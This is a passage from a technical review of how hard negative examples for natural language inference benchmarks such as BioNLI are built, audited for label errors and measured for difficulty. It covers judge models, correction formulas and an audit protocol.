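Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, kept each scientific claim unchanged and varied the evidence. They paired claims with passages that shared the claim's vocabulary or came from a cited paper, but shouldn't be enough to support or refute the claim. Two annotators checked 250 of these pairs and found that the evidence was truly insufficient in 223 (89.2%). The passage supported the claim in 5.6% of the pairs and refuted it in 5.2%.

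| Negatives | Checked | Correct | What counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioNLI, written by a model | 50 | 86% | The abstract does not support the sentence |
| Falsesum | 200 | 86% intrinsic, 81% extrinsic | The article does not support the sentence |
| ScienceJudge | 100 | 94% | The edit introduces the intended error and no other |
| Claims with one corrupted reasoning step | 685 | 85% | The document clearly rules the claim out |
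| Claims with related but insufficient evidence | 250 | 89% | The evidence neither supports nor refutes the claim |
| LawngNLI, all three labels, long premises | 140 | 89% | The label matches the one that both workers chose |
| KBIN | 93 | 97% | The claim does not follow from the original claim |

KBIN's high figure comes from comparing the new claim with the original claim, not the evidence, so it can't show whether the cited abstract happens to support the new claim. For the corrupted reasoning steps, one author did all the checking. *When Verification Fails* defends this on the grounds that the question is a clear yes or no and the aim was diagnosis, not a reusable dataset. However, the author knew where each error was meant to be, which made them more likely to find one.

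MuSciClaims found no errors when it checked its human-edited claims, while an ordinary automatic generator mislabels roughly 5% to 20% of its negatives. So automatic methods are still clearly less accurate than careful people.

### How wrong labels distort a model's score

Suppose a test set contains negatives, and a share e of them are really entailed. Let r be the model's recall on real negatives, meaning the share it correctly rejects, and let s be the share of entailed pairs that it correctly accepts. The real negatives contribute (1 − e)r to its score. On the mislabelled ones, the model gets credit only when it makes a mistake and rejects a supported claim, which happens with probability 1 − s. So:

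observed recall = (1 − e)r + e(1 − s)

Solving for the quantity of interest gives r = (observed recall − e(1 − s)) / (1 − e).

For BioNLI's constrained sentences, the expert check suggests e = 0.16, and one biomedical model had an observed recall of 0.60. The paper doesn't report s, but if we assume a plausible value of 0.75, then r = (0.60 − 0.04) / 0.84, or about 0.67, somewhat higher than the observed recall. But only 25 sentences were checked, so the interval for e is wide, from about 0.06 to 0.35. Over that range r goes from 0.62 to 0.79, which makes it hard to say whether the model is poor or fairly good. The calculation also assumes that the model treats mislabelled negatives like any other entailed pair. If many of them nearly copy the abstract, s will be higher for them and the correction larger.

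The observed score minus the true recall is e(1 − r − s), so wrong labels lower the score of any model with r + s above 1, which includes every model better than guessing. A perfect model would score 84% here.

Mislabeled negatives can also reverse the ranking of two models. For example, model A rejects 90% of real negatives and accepts 90% of entailed pairs, while model B rejects 88% and accepts only 60%. If 16% of the test's negatives are actually supported (e = 0.16), A scores 77% on them and B scores 80%, although A is better at both tasks. B scores higher because it rejects more of the supported claims that are mislabeled as negatives.

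Mislabelled negatives are also overrepresented among the examples that a model fails. In the BioNLI case, the model fails 40% of the negatives. Mislabelled negatives that it correctly accepts as supported make up 0.16 × 0.75 = 12% of all negatives, so about three in ten of its apparent failures are label errors. This share rises as models improve. If a model is right 95% of the time on both supported and unsupported claims, and 5% of the negatives are mislabelled, half of its apparent failures on the negatives are label errors.

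*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found a similar pattern in image benchmarks built from items that models get wrong. For the five most accurate models, 31% to 37% of the errors were on images that judge models considered mislabelled. Accepting the corrected answers as well as the original ones raised the best model's score from 42.5% to 53.0%. Accepting extra answers can only raise a score, so the true gain may be smaller. Still, keeping only the negatives that fool a model, as VAULT does, will probably leave a higher share of wrong labels than in the original pool.

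### Judge models

Checking every example by hand is too expensive for a large dataset, so builders often use another language model. This raises the circularity objection again, because a model is grading work that a model produced. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) addresses the objection for a judge of product and film recommendations by comparing the judge's decisions with human labels and reporting the remaining error. This is a good solution if someone collects the human labels.

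The choice of judge also matters. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used two prompting methods to have five Qwen and Llama models edit news items, film reviews and SNLI hypotheses so that the correct label would change. Fifteen judge models labelled the results, and an edit counted as a success if its label differed from the original's. Ninety native English speakers then labelled 45 edits for each combination of dataset, generator and prompting method.

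The researchers grouped the judges by their relationship to the generator. For each group, they counted how often its judges came closest to the human success rate and how often its judges came furthest from it, then divided the first count by the second.

- Judges from another model family, without extra training on the dataset, had the best ratio, 2.17.
- Judges with the generator's architecture that had learned from a stronger third model's outputs had a ratio of 0.83.
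- Judges from another family that had trained on the dataset had the worst ratio, 0.54.

The last result is surprising because those judges, versions of BERT and RoBERTa, were among the most accurate on the ordinary test sets, scoring about 88% on SNLI. Wang and colleagues suspect contamination, in which a judge is biased because it was trained on the dataset or shares an architecture with the generator. For SNLI, a likely mechanism is the artifacts described earlier. A classifier that has learned to associate "sleeping" with contradiction will do well on hypotheses written by SNLI's crowd workers but badly on edits where the word doesn't signal contradiction.

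Independent judges can still be inaccurate. Mistral-Large belongs to the best group of judges, but under one of the two prompting methods, it was the furthest from the human raters on SNLI for all five generators. Even the best judges differed from the human success rate by 22.78 points on average. Judges counted fewer successes than people did on SNLI, and usually more on film reviews. Wang and colleagues conclude that a fully automatic pipeline is inadequate.

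#### The odd result on SNLI

The human raters counted all 450 sampled SNLI edits as successes, 45 for each of the ten combinations of generator and prompting method. The judges put the success rate between 38% and 86%.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the raters reacted to inserted keywords while the judges reasoned more carefully. This is unlikely to be the full explanation. If each edit had just a 1% chance of being rated as keeping its original label, the chance that all 450 would be rated as changing it would be about 1%. Agreement between raters was only moderate across the study (0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect), so some stray votes for the original label should have appeared.

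Other details of the study raise doubts. Its instructions call the edited texts "explanations" and describe the study as a test of how well people can predict a model's behaviour. The paper reports that at least two people judged each edit, but 90 people judging 15 edits each would give 1,350 judgments, only one for each of the 1,350 edits. A mistake in how the study presented or processed the SNLI items seems more likely than perfect edits. If so, the SNLI part of the 22.78-point gap is weak evidence about the judges, and inference is the task that matters here.

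#### Several judges, and correcting one judge

Two judges can also disagree widely. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) checked the same 2,000 claims from Reddit's AI search tool with the MiniCheck classifier and a language model. MiniCheck flagged 28.8% of them as unsupported and the language model flagged 11.0%, with 8.7% flagged by both. Both flagged finance claims most often, so a judge may be more reliable for comparing kinds of edit than for estimating how many labels are wrong.

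Adding more judges has limited benefit because models tend to make the same mistakes. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, had 32 models label examples from three inference datasets that many people had also labelled. Based on their errors against the standard label, the 32 models were equivalent to only about two judges with independent errors. VAULT's requirement that three judges agree is therefore a weaker safeguard than it appears. Which models are on the panel matters more than how many there are. In small panels, replacing one or two of the most accurate models with less accurate ones that made different mistakes increased the panel's diversity by 25% to 56% and slightly improved its accuracy.

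If a builder knows how often a judge errs, simple algebra can correct its verdict. Let p be the share of generated negatives that the judge accepts as unsupported. Let q₁ be the share of truly unsupported claims that it accepts, and q₀ the share of truly supported claims that it rejects. The corrected share of valid negatives is:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

This is the label-error formula solved for a different unknown. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the estimator from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, recommends estimating q₀ and q₁ from human-labelled examples, and adds a confidence interval.

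Suppose a judge accepts 90% of the generated negatives. On the human-labelled examples, it accepts 98% of the unsupported claims but catches only half of the supported ones (q₀ = 0.5). Then θ = 0.40 / 0.48, so about 83% of the negatives are valid. The least certain input is q₀, because accidentally true claims are rare and a small sample contains few of them. If that half is 5 out of 10, the interval for q₀ is roughly 24% to 76%, and θ could be anywhere from 63% to 89%.

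*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because the denominator is then close to zero. The recommender study got unstable results for a film catalogue, where it had only three human labels of the rarer kind and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.

### When people disagree

Human labels are also an imperfect standard, because annotators disagree. In LawngNLI, two workers independently labelled each example and agreed on about 76%. Bruno and Roth measured accuracy only on those examples, so their 88.8% figure excludes the quarter that people found hardest. Accuracy rose to 94.7% when both workers also said they were "definitely" sure, but that covers fewer than half of the agreed long-premise cases. A check of hard negatives that drops every contested example will overstate validity in the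 same way.

Two people can also agree on the wrong answer. One LawngNLI hypothesis says that a non-medical source must meet two conditions before an agency gives it the weight of a medical one. The opinion confirms the second condition but contradicts the first. The program labelled the pair a contradiction, but both workers chose entailment, probably because they checked only the second condition. Bruno and Roth judge the program's label correct. Mistakes like this are especially likely with long claims that contain one false detail, such as most of BioNLI's negatives.

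Other disagreements have no right answer. Readers of the drug premise would probably split over "Drug A inhibits enzyme B", with some accepting it because of the liver result and others rejecting it because of the kidney result. Li, Yu and Li treat such splits as information and compare their judges with the full distribution of human answers. For a negative example, the useful figure is the share of readers who consider the claim supported. If four in ten do, the example is a poor test item, even though its majority label is "not entailed".

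### Consistency tests without human labels

A builder can find some errors without any human labels by checking whether a judge's answers fit together. Wu and Last test this with four rules, where P is the premise, H the original hypothesis and H′ the edited one:

1. If P entails H and H entails H′, then P entails H′.
2. If P entails H and H contradicts H′, then P contradicts H′.
3. If P is neutral towards H and H entails H′, then P does not contradict H′.
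4. If P is neutral towards H and H contradicts H′, then P does not entail H′.

The second rule addresses the circularity objection, and the fourth keeps "not entailed" correct when the original claim turns out to be neutral. For every antonym edit, the same model labels all the pairs, and Wu and Last count how often its answers break a rule. They use only edits where the model gives the same label, entailment or contradiction, from H to H′ and from H′ to H.

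The models broke the second rule most often, in 12% to 52% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. The highest rates are imprecise because they come from small sets of adversarial examples, but the rates were still 26% to 35% on MultiNLI, which the models were trained on. They broke the fourth rule in at most 8% of cases. In one example, the premise is that officials "don't rule out regulation in the future". The model predicted that the premise entails "Regulation is a possibility for the future", and that "Regulation is a possibility for the past" contradicts that claim, but it also predicted that the premise entails the claim about the past.

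Checking for broken rules is an easy way to detect that at least one of the three labels is wrong, though it doesn't show which. Consistent answers are much weaker evidence that the labels are right. A judge that goes by shared words could decide that the drug premise entails "Drug A inhibits enzyme B", that this claim entails "Enzyme B inhibits drug A", and that the premise entails the swapped claim too. These answers satisfy the first rule, but the last two are wrong.

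The rules also don't apply when H is neutral towards H′, because the premise may then entail H′, contradict it or do neither. This is the case for role swaps, entity replacements and most changes of condition, so people still have to check those.

### An audit protocol

The procedure below combines the best parts of these checks.

1. **Sample each type of edit separately.** One overall rate can hide a bad rule behind several good ones. If 90 of 100 sampled edits are valid, the 95% interval runs from about 83% to 94%. With 45 of 50, it runs from 79% to 96%. For a small group, such as BioNLI's 116 entity replacements from the same abstract, the raters can check everything.

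2. **Hide the intended label.** Qiu, Han and Huang gave their annotators packets without the intended labels, the models' predictions or any sign of how each pair was made. The recommender study did the opposite, since its labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, and the paper admits that this pulls raters towards it.

3. **Mix in supported claims.** Raters who know that everything should be unsupported will tend to find it so. Supported claims also make agreement more informative. In the audit by Qiu, Han and Huang, the annotators chose the same label 94.4% of the time, but agreement beyond chance was only 0.73, because nearly nine in ten pairs had the same correct label and even careless raters would often have matched.

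4. **Ask for three labels and allow two ways out.** The raters choose entailment, contradiction or neutral, or mark the pair as ambiguous or unreadable. The builder can then report validity both ways. In the same audit, 89.2% of the pairs had exactly the intended label, but the refuted pairs would also be correct under "not supported", which brings the rate to 94.4%.

5. **Use two independent raters and settle disagreements with reasons.** Each rater copies the words in the premise that support or conflict with the claim. This forces them to look at every part of a long claim, which might have prevented the mistake over the two conditions in LawngNLI. The report should give agreement before discussion, and contested examples should stay in the count.

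6. **Report counts and intervals, then correct the scores.** The error rate for each type of edit goes into the label-error formula for that type. An overall rate should weight each type by its size in the dataset. Even an audit that finds no errors in 100 examples is compatible with a true error rate of almost 4%.

7. **Calibrate a judge model on the audited examples before using it on the rest.** The judge should come from a different model family and have no extra training on the dataset. Claims that it flags as supported go back to a person, who can move the truly supported ones to the positive class. Such claims are useful there, because they look edited and are still true.

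## Measuring how difficult the negatives are

A model can fail on a negative example for three reasons, and only the first makes the example usefully difficult. The inference may be hard, as with "Drug A inhibits enzyme B in kidney cells", where the model has to match each result to the right kind of cell. The label may be wrong. If a dataset wrongly marks "Drug A inhibits enzyme B at 10 mg" as unsupported, a model that accepts the claim is scored as incorrect. Or the sentence may be so odd that nobody can tell what it claims, like BioNLI's "pH-induced ABA(i) increase".

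Odd wording can also make an example too easy, because a model can learn to reject whatever reads badly. Raters can distinguish odd wording from wrong labels if they can record it separately. The instructions for a Hebrew inference dataset in *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026) add a fourth label, "incoherent", for hypotheses so badly formed that a reader can't judge their meaning. Dataset builders can then set those sentences aside before measuring the rest.

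### Recall for each type of edit

The simplest measure of difficulty is a model's recall on each type of edit:

recall = negatives of this type that the model rejects / all negatives of this type

Bastan and colleagues used two biomedical language models, PubMedBERT and BioLinkBERT, to measure how difficult the negatives in BioNLI are. Both models were small, and the researchers trained only their top three layers, so some of the failures may be due to the models rather than the examples. The researchers also trained a second copy of each model on the hypotheses alone.

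| Edit | Test examples | PubMedBERT, hypothesis only | PubMedBERT, with premise | BioLinkBERT, hypothesis only | BioLinkBERT, with premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap entity names | 2,000 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Swap entity positions | 2,000 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Replace an entity from the text | 15 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Replace an entity from outside | 1,524 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.99 |
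| Negate a verb | 810 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Change a number | 314 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Replace an interaction word with its antonym | 340 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Written under NeuroLogic constraints | 102 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Model's own errors | 21 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.57 |

The 97% on role swaps is recall, though the paper's abstract calls it an F1 score and its introduction calls it accuracy. The difference matters because a model that rejects everything has perfect recall.

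The overall scores have a similar problem. The paper gives BioLinkBERT an F1 of 0.77 on true conclusions and 0.76 on negatives, and concludes from such scores that the task remains unsolved. But 0.76 is also the unweighted average of the nine recalls in the last column, and the same holds for the other three columns. The 21 sentences in the bottom row therefore count as much as 2,000 name swaps. If every test example counts equally, BioLinkBERT rejects about 93% of the negatives, and its true F1 on them would also be about 0.93. The dataset as a whole was much easier than the overall scores suggest, and the difficulty is concentrated in a few small groups.

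The group sizes limit what we can conclude. If a model rejects 12 of 21 examples, the 95% interval for its recall runs from 0.37 to 0.76. For the constrained sentences, it runs from about 0.46 to 0.65. Among the hard groups, only the antonym edits are numerous enough for a fairly precise estimate, with an interval of 0.54 to 0.64. The published counts may also be wrong, since no whole number of correct answers out of 15 gives a recall of 0.50.

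#### What "chance" means for recall

Bastan and colleagues describe the hardest types as barely better than chance, apparently because the recalls are close to 0.5. But for recall, chance isn't fixed at one half. Suppose a model can't tell a type of negative from a true conclusion at all. It will then reject those negatives exactly as often as it rejects true conclusions. A fairer measure subtracts that rate:

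d = r − (1 − s) = r + s − 1

Here r is the recall on the negatives and s is the share of true conclusions that the model accepts, as in the label-error formula. The result is 0 for a model that can't tell negatives from true conclusions and 1 for a perfect model.

The paper doesn't give s, but its F1 scores allow an estimate. F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of true conclusions the model accepts, FN the number it rejects, and FP the number of negatives it accepts. BioLinkBERT accepts about 490 of the 7,126 test negatives. With 2,000 true conclusions and an F1 of 0.77, TP must be about 1,560, so s is about 0.78. For the constrained sentences, d is then 0.56 + 0.78 − 1 = 0.34. This is a weak result, but the model rejected 56% of these sentences, and a model guessing at random with the same s would have rejected only 22%.

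The same calculation shows that training on BioNLI's balanced version, which caps each rule at 500 training examples, mostly made BioLinkBERT more likely to reject any claim. Its recall on the constrained sentences rose from 0.56 to 0.68, but its F1 on true conclusions fell from 0.77 to 0.69, which implies that it accepted only about 69% of them. As a result, d rose only from 0.34 to 0.37. Recall on antonyms fell from 0.59 to 0.49.

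### What a model can do without the premise

The hypothesis-only baseline measures how much of the answer the claim gives away by itself. The useful figure for each type of edit is the gain from adding the premise:

premise gain = recall with the premise − recall without it

Access to the premise adds only 0.05 or 0.06 on role swaps. A model without the premise already rejects at least 90% of them, because the role tags reveal the answer. Swaps make up 4,000 of the 7,126 test negatives, so more than half of the negatives are of little use for measuring whether a model can read an abstract. Removing the tags would be easy, but the two kinds of swap would then usually produce identical sentences.

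The gain is largest for entities from outside the abstract, from 0.64–0.69 to 0.98–0.99. But a model only has to check whether the name appears in the premise, so the large gain shows that the premise is necessary, not that the inference is hard. Number changes show a smaller gain, from 0.54–0.64 to about 0.81, probably because the new number does occur in the abstract and a model has to check what it refers to.

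Verb negations are fairly easy without the premise, at 0.81–0.82. This fits the older finding that negation words often give contradictions away.

PubMedBERT rejects 56% of the antonym edits with or without the premise. BioLinkBERT's recall on them rises from 0.48 to 0.59 when it sees the premise, but it also accepts fewer true conclusions, about 78% against 88% for its hypothesis-only copy, by the estimate above. Its d therefore barely changes, from 0.36 without the premise to 0.37 with it. Neither model seems to have learned to compare "decrease" in the claim with a measured rise in the abstract. The antonym edits are the best candidates for hard negatives among BioNLI's rule-made edits, but no expert checked their labels, and wrong labels would also keep recall low.

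A hypothesis-only score depends on the classifier used. A high score proves that the hypotheses contain clues to the label, but a low score can't prove that the dataset is free of artifacts, because a stronger classifier might exploit a clue that this one missed.

### Consistency over all edits of one claim

Recall treats each negative separately, so a model can score well on the negatives while rejecting the true claims they came from. Consistency avoids this by scoring whole groups. Take n groups, each containing a true claim and all its edits:

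C = (number of groups in which the model labels every member correctly) / n

Because one mistake makes a whole group count as wrong, C falls quickly as groups grow. For example, a BioNLI group might contain a true conclusion, two role swaps, an outside entity and a negated verb. If BioLinkBERT's mistakes were independent, it would get the whole group right with probability 0.78 × 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.86, or about 63%. Wrong labels also lower C. If 10% of the negatives are really supported, even a perfect model fails about a third of the groups with four edits.

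Bastan and colleagues report that the models got no group in BioNLI's development set entirely right, and got at least 70% of the members right in only 30% of the groups. They take this as evidence that the models lack robust reasoning.

The consistency score of zero is hard to reconcile with the other reported scores. The recalls in the table imply that BioLinkBERT gets about 810 of the 11,336 development negatives wrong. To reach an F1 of 0.77 on true conclusions, the model must accept at least 63% of them, so it gets at most about 1,120 of the 3,000 wrong. Even if each of these mistakes fell in a different group, more than 1,000 groups would be entirely correct. Bastan and colleagues also used the development set to choose the best version of each model, so the scores there should be no worse than on the test set. A mistake in the consistency calculation seems likely, so the figure of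 zero is not safe to cite as a measure of difficulty.

### What the errors have in common

Bastan and colleagues sorted 50 of BioLinkBERT's mistakes by cause:

| Cause | Share | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Similar entity names | 26% | The edit replaces an entity with one whose name looks like it or partly overlaps |
| Mixed-up noun phrases | 20% | A small detail such as a hyphen changes which entity acts on which |
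| Mixed-up mechanisms | 18% | The abstract reports two related experiments on the same entities, and the conclusion concerns one |
| Unrelated information | 16% | A lot of other text separates the sentences that mention the two entities |
| Abbreviations | 10% | The abstract gives a name in full once and abbreviates it afterwards |
| Several pieces of information | 10% | The model has to combine statements to reach the conclusion |

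A test of inference should include the mixed-up experiments and the need to combine statements. It is less clear that the similar names should be included, because a reader without a biology degree could also confuse two proteins.

The list has no category for wrong labels or odd sentences. Yet the experts who checked 50 of the generated negatives rejected about one in seven, and a model's failures usually contain a higher share of wrong labels than the dataset does. Some of the model's 50 mistakes were therefore probably correct answers. An error analysis is more informative if the analyst first checks whether the label is right, then whether the sentence makes sense, and only then looks for a cause.

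### Measuring single examples

Averages can't tell a builder which examples to keep. Two methods give each example its own score.

Dataset cartography, which Swabha Swayamdipta and colleagues introduced in 2020, follows a model's confidence during training. The model goes through the training data several times, and each pass is an epoch. Let p₁ to p_E be the probabilities that it gives to an example's assigned label after each of E epochs. The method computes their mean and their spread:

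confidence μ = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_E) / E

variability σ = √( [(p₁ − μ)² + … + (p_E − μ)²] / E )

Suppose the probabilities for the kidney claim are 0.30, 0.45, 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90. The confidence is 0.60 and the variability is 0.21, which is typical of an example that the model gradually learns. A swap that the model can detect from the role tags might have probabilities above 0.95 from the start, with almost no variability. An accidentally true claim labelled "not entailed" might have probabilities of 0.10, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, which gives a confidence of 0.06 and a variability of 0.02. Swayamdipta and colleagues found that the region of low confidence and low variability often contains labelling errors. It also contains correctly labelled examples that are too hard for the model, so a person still has to check the examples there.

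The other score is pointwise V-information (PVI), which Kawin Ethayarajh, Yejin Choi and Swayamdipta proposed in 2022. It measures, in bits, how much an input helps a given type of model to predict the label. The original version compares a model that sees the input with one that sees nothing. For negative examples, the more useful comparison is between a model with the premise and one without it:

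PVI = log₂ p(label | premise and hypothesis) − log₂ p(label | hypothesis)

If the probability of the right label for the kidney claim rises from 0.5 to 0.9 when the model gets the premise, the claim scores 0.85 bits. A role swap that goes from 0.92 to 0.97 scores only 0.08 bits, because the probability was already high without the premise. A negative score means that the premise made the model less likely to choose the assigned label. If the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the score is −1.3 bits. Either the model misinterpreted the premise, or the premise supports the claim and the label is wrong.

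Cartography applies only to training examples, while PVI also works on test examples. Both depend on the model, so scores from PubMedBERT may not identify the examples that are hard for a much stronger model.

### When an odd sentence gives the answer away

The best-documented odd negatives come from tests that give a model a photo as the premise and have it choose between the true caption and a hard negative. Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *SUGARCREPE* that earlier tests of this kind made their negatives with rules that replaced, swapped or shuffled words, which produced captions such as "The grass is eating the horse" and "Empty zebras".

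Hsieh and colleagues exploited this without training a model. They used one existing model that rates how plausible a statement is and another that rates grammar, and chose whichever caption scored higher. Without access to the photos, these models beat all 17 versions of CLIP, a widely used family of models that compare images with text, on 9 of 10 existing tasks.

They then built a new test, SugarCrepe, in three stages:

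1. ChatGPT wrote the negatives, with instructions to keep them fluent and sensible.
2. People compared each negative with its photo and removed those that were accidentally true.
3. A program balanced the rest. For each pair of captions, it computed how much higher the true caption scored than the false one on plausibility and on grammar, and placed the pair on a grid. It then dropped pairs at random until each cell held as many as the cell opposite it.

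After the third stage, neither score favours the true caption, and the two text-only programs get about 50%. The balancing guarantees this result, so the result doesn't rule out other clues. A classifier trained on the captions alone would be a stronger test.

The best CLIP models reached 97% when the false caption replaced an object. On swaps they scored only 67% for objects and 75% for attributes, while people got at least 99%. These models were released by 2023, but their low scores suggest that swaps can be hard once the wording no longer reveals which caption is false. The high score on replaced objects may be partly because ChatGPT was told to write a scene "as different as possible from the original scene". One negative replaced two bears play-fighting in water with a flock of ducks, which makes the caption reliably false but not very close to the true one.

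Artifacts in the older benchmarks had also made training on hard negatives look more useful than it was. Extra training on swaps raised a CLIP model's score from 69% to 94% on swaps generated by rules, but only from 71% to 76% on the swaps in SugarCrepe.

### Telling failed reasoning from unfamiliar wording

An edit changes a claim's words as well as its meaning, so a model might fail on the edited claim just because the new words are unfamiliar or because the claim shares fewer words with the premise. *MERGE* (Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze, 2025) isolates this effect by taking a word that occurs in both the premise and the hypothesis and replacing it in both places. In the drug example, "liver" could become "lung" throughout. The reasoning, label, sentence structure and number of shared words stay the same.

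Language models that fill in blanks suggest the new words. A word qualifies only if it is the same part of speech as the original, is more probable in that position, and does not appear elsewhere in the pair. Zgreabăn and colleagues started from the SNLI test set and made 20 variants per problem for each word class (nouns, verbs and adjectives). Two of the researchers rated 100 of the final variants and found 91 good.

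A model's score is its pattern accuracy, the share of problems where it gets at least a chosen proportion of the variants right. At a threshold of 100%, this is the same as consistency. The threshold is set at 90% to allow for the flawed variants.

Individual variants were barely harder than the originals. One model's accuracy rose slightly, and the others' fell by less than two points. Pattern accuracy at the 90% threshold was 4 to 9 points below accuracy on the originals, and for most models the two matched only when the threshold was lowered to between 50% and 60%. The models were therefore somewhat sensitive to irrelevant words, but not enough for unfamiliar wording to explain a recall of 0.56 on antonyms.

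Strange words didn't seem to hurt the models' performance much. When Zgreabăn and colleagues scrambled the letters of the replacement words, the models did better on these variants than on the fluent ones at the strictest thresholds. This may be because a scrambled word is equally meaningless in the premise and the hypothesis, so a model can only match one occurrence to the other.

If a model got the original problem right, it also passed the 90% threshold on the variants about 93% of the time, but it almost never passed if it got the original wrong. Variants are therefore a useful check on a hard negative, because if a model fails on all 20 versions of a claim, the wording isn't the cause.

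Problems that models consistently get wrong may be mislabelled. On 31 of the 2,222 problems, no model got any variant right, and when Zgreabăn and colleagues inspected these problems, only 29% had a correct label. The paper also reports that 6 of the 32 problems with an average accuracy below 5% had correct labels. The two counts are not quite consistent, but in both, most of the "hardest" problems were mislabelled.

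### Edits that change the label and edits that keep it

All of BioNLI's edits are meant to make a claim false. A model could therefore do well by learning to spot edited sentences, without checking whether the edit makes the claim false. To detect this, a test also needs edits that leave the claim true.

A 2024 competition on clinical trials at SemEval, an annual series of language-processing contests, was based on the NLI4CT dataset. According to *A MISMATCHED Benchmark for Scientific Natural Language Inference* (2025), NLI4CT contains clinical trial reports and statements that people labelled as entailment or contradiction. The organisers altered the statements using both kinds of change and scored each kind separately.

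- **Faithfulness** covers edits that change the label. Among the statements whose original version the model labelled correctly, it is the share of edits for which the model's answer changes.
- **Consistency** covers edits that keep the label. It is the share of edits for which the model's answer stays the same.

If f(x) is 1 when the model answers "entailment" for the original statement and 0 otherwise, and f(x′) is the same for the edited one, the two scores average these quantities over N edits:

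faithfulness = (1/N) Σ |f(x) − f(x′)|

consistency = (1/N) Σ (1 − |f(x) − f(x′)|)

In the drug example, changing the claim from liver to kidney cells tests faithfulness, and rewriting it as "Enzyme B is inhibited by drug A in liver cells" tests consistency. A model has to follow the meaning to do well on both. One that always gives the same answer scores 0 on faithfulness and 1 on consistency, and one that changes its answer whenever the wording changes gets the reverse.

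Unlike the group measure above, the competition's "consistency" compares the model's answers with each other, not with the correct label. A model that wrongly rejects both versions of a true claim gets full marks on the competition's measure but fails on group consistency, so it is best to report both.

### How language models score on BioNLI

The largest recent test of BioNLI is in *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested 56 models on six medical datasets in 12 languages without training them on the tasks first. Claude 4.0 Sonnet did best on the English version of BioNLI, with about 75% of the pairs right. DeepSeek-R1 got 74%, GPT-5 and o4-mini got 73%, and GPT-4o got only 45%. Reasoning seemed to help, since DeepSeek-R1 beat its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, by about 10 points.

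All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5 ran at its minimum reasoning setting, so newer systems would probably do better. But the more serious problem is what the scores measure.

Yang and colleagues appear to have renamed the label "not entailed" as "contradiction". Their sample item has a premise about preparations of plasminogen, a blood protein, and the hypothesis that "some AKT-induced remains in the form of an inactive AKT-induced intermediate". A program seems to have replaced "plasminogen" with "AKT-induced", a fragment it wrongly treated as the name of an entity. The listed answer is "Contradiction", but the premise never mentions AKT, so it can't contradict a claim about it. The hypothesis is also ungrammatical, so the item would be a poor test of inference even with the right label.

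The new name matters most if a model can answer "neutral". A careful model would give that answer for this item and for most claims with an outside entity, and would be marked wrong each time. Some models gave answers other than the two labels. Mistral-7B got about 3% of the English pairs right, far below the score for always answering "entailment". Its other answers may have been "neutral" or replies in the wrong format.

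The accuracy figures also lack a baseline. In the published BioNLI test set, 78% of the pairs are negatives, so always answering "not entailed" would score 78%, higher than any of the 56 models. Yang and colleagues used a smaller version, with 4,450 pairs left after screening. Its balance may differ, but their results in other languages suggest that it is similar. The table gives accuracy in English and in a language the model handles badly. MedNLI, the comparison dataset, takes its premises from patients' records and has three labels, which experts assigned.

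| Model | Weak language | BioNLI, English | BioNLI, weak language | MedNLI, English | MedNLI, weak language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Wolof | 65% | 71% | 84% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wolof | 58% | 69% | 83% | 34% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yoruba | 50% | 71% | 78% | 35% |

On MedNLI, all three models fall to about the level of guessing among three labels in languages they barely know. On BioNLI the same models improve, probably because they almost always answer "contradiction" when they can't follow the text, which is correct for roughly 70% of the pairs. In Zulu, Qwen2.5-72B got 29% and Claude 3.5 Haiku 26%, about what a model would score by always answering "entailment".

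A score of 75% could therefore come from a model that reads abstracts well but accepts some false claims, or from one that rejects nearly everything. To measure how hard BioNLI is for current models, a researcher would have to give the model the answers "supported" and "not supported" to choose from, leave out the role tags, and report the recall for each type of edit alongside the share of true conclusions the model accepts.

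## How automatic negatives compare with human-written ones

Human work is the obvious baseline for judging automatic negatives, and researchers have organized it in several ways. For contrast sets, experts edit existing test examples. For counterfactually augmented data, crowd workers rewrite examples to fit a new label, and for Adversarial NLI they write examples meant to fool a model. In Polyjuice, a language model writes the new sentences and crowd workers label them.

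### Contrast sets

To build a contrast set, someone who knows the dataset well slightly changes an example from an existing test set, usually so that the correct label changes, and labels the result. No model takes part, so the edits don't target one system's weaknesses. The circularity objection doesn't arise either, because an expert decides every label.

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* presents such sets for ten datasets. None of them is an NLI dataset, but three come close:

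- **BoolQ** pairs a paragraph with a yes/no question, which works much like a hypothesis. One paragraph explains that every US president since John Adams in 1800 has lived in the White House. The editors changed "Does the president live in the White House?" to "Did George Washington live in the White House?"
- **PERSPECTRUM** pairs a question for debate with an argument, and the label records whether the argument is for or against. "Should we live in space?" became "Should we drop the ambition to live in space?", which reverses the label without using "not".
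- **NLVR2** pairs a sentence with two photos, so the photos are the premise. Annotators changed "at least one dog" to "exactly one dog", or kept the sentence and replaced a photo.

Some edits to a fourth dataset, MATRES, are structural in the sense used here. The task in MATRES is to decide which of two events in a news story came first, and replacing "once" with "before" reverses the order. An existing model got 63% of the edited MATRES examples right.

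For BoolQ, one person wrote every edit and another verified it. For PERSPECTRUM, one person negated the question and two others labelled the negated version against the argument.

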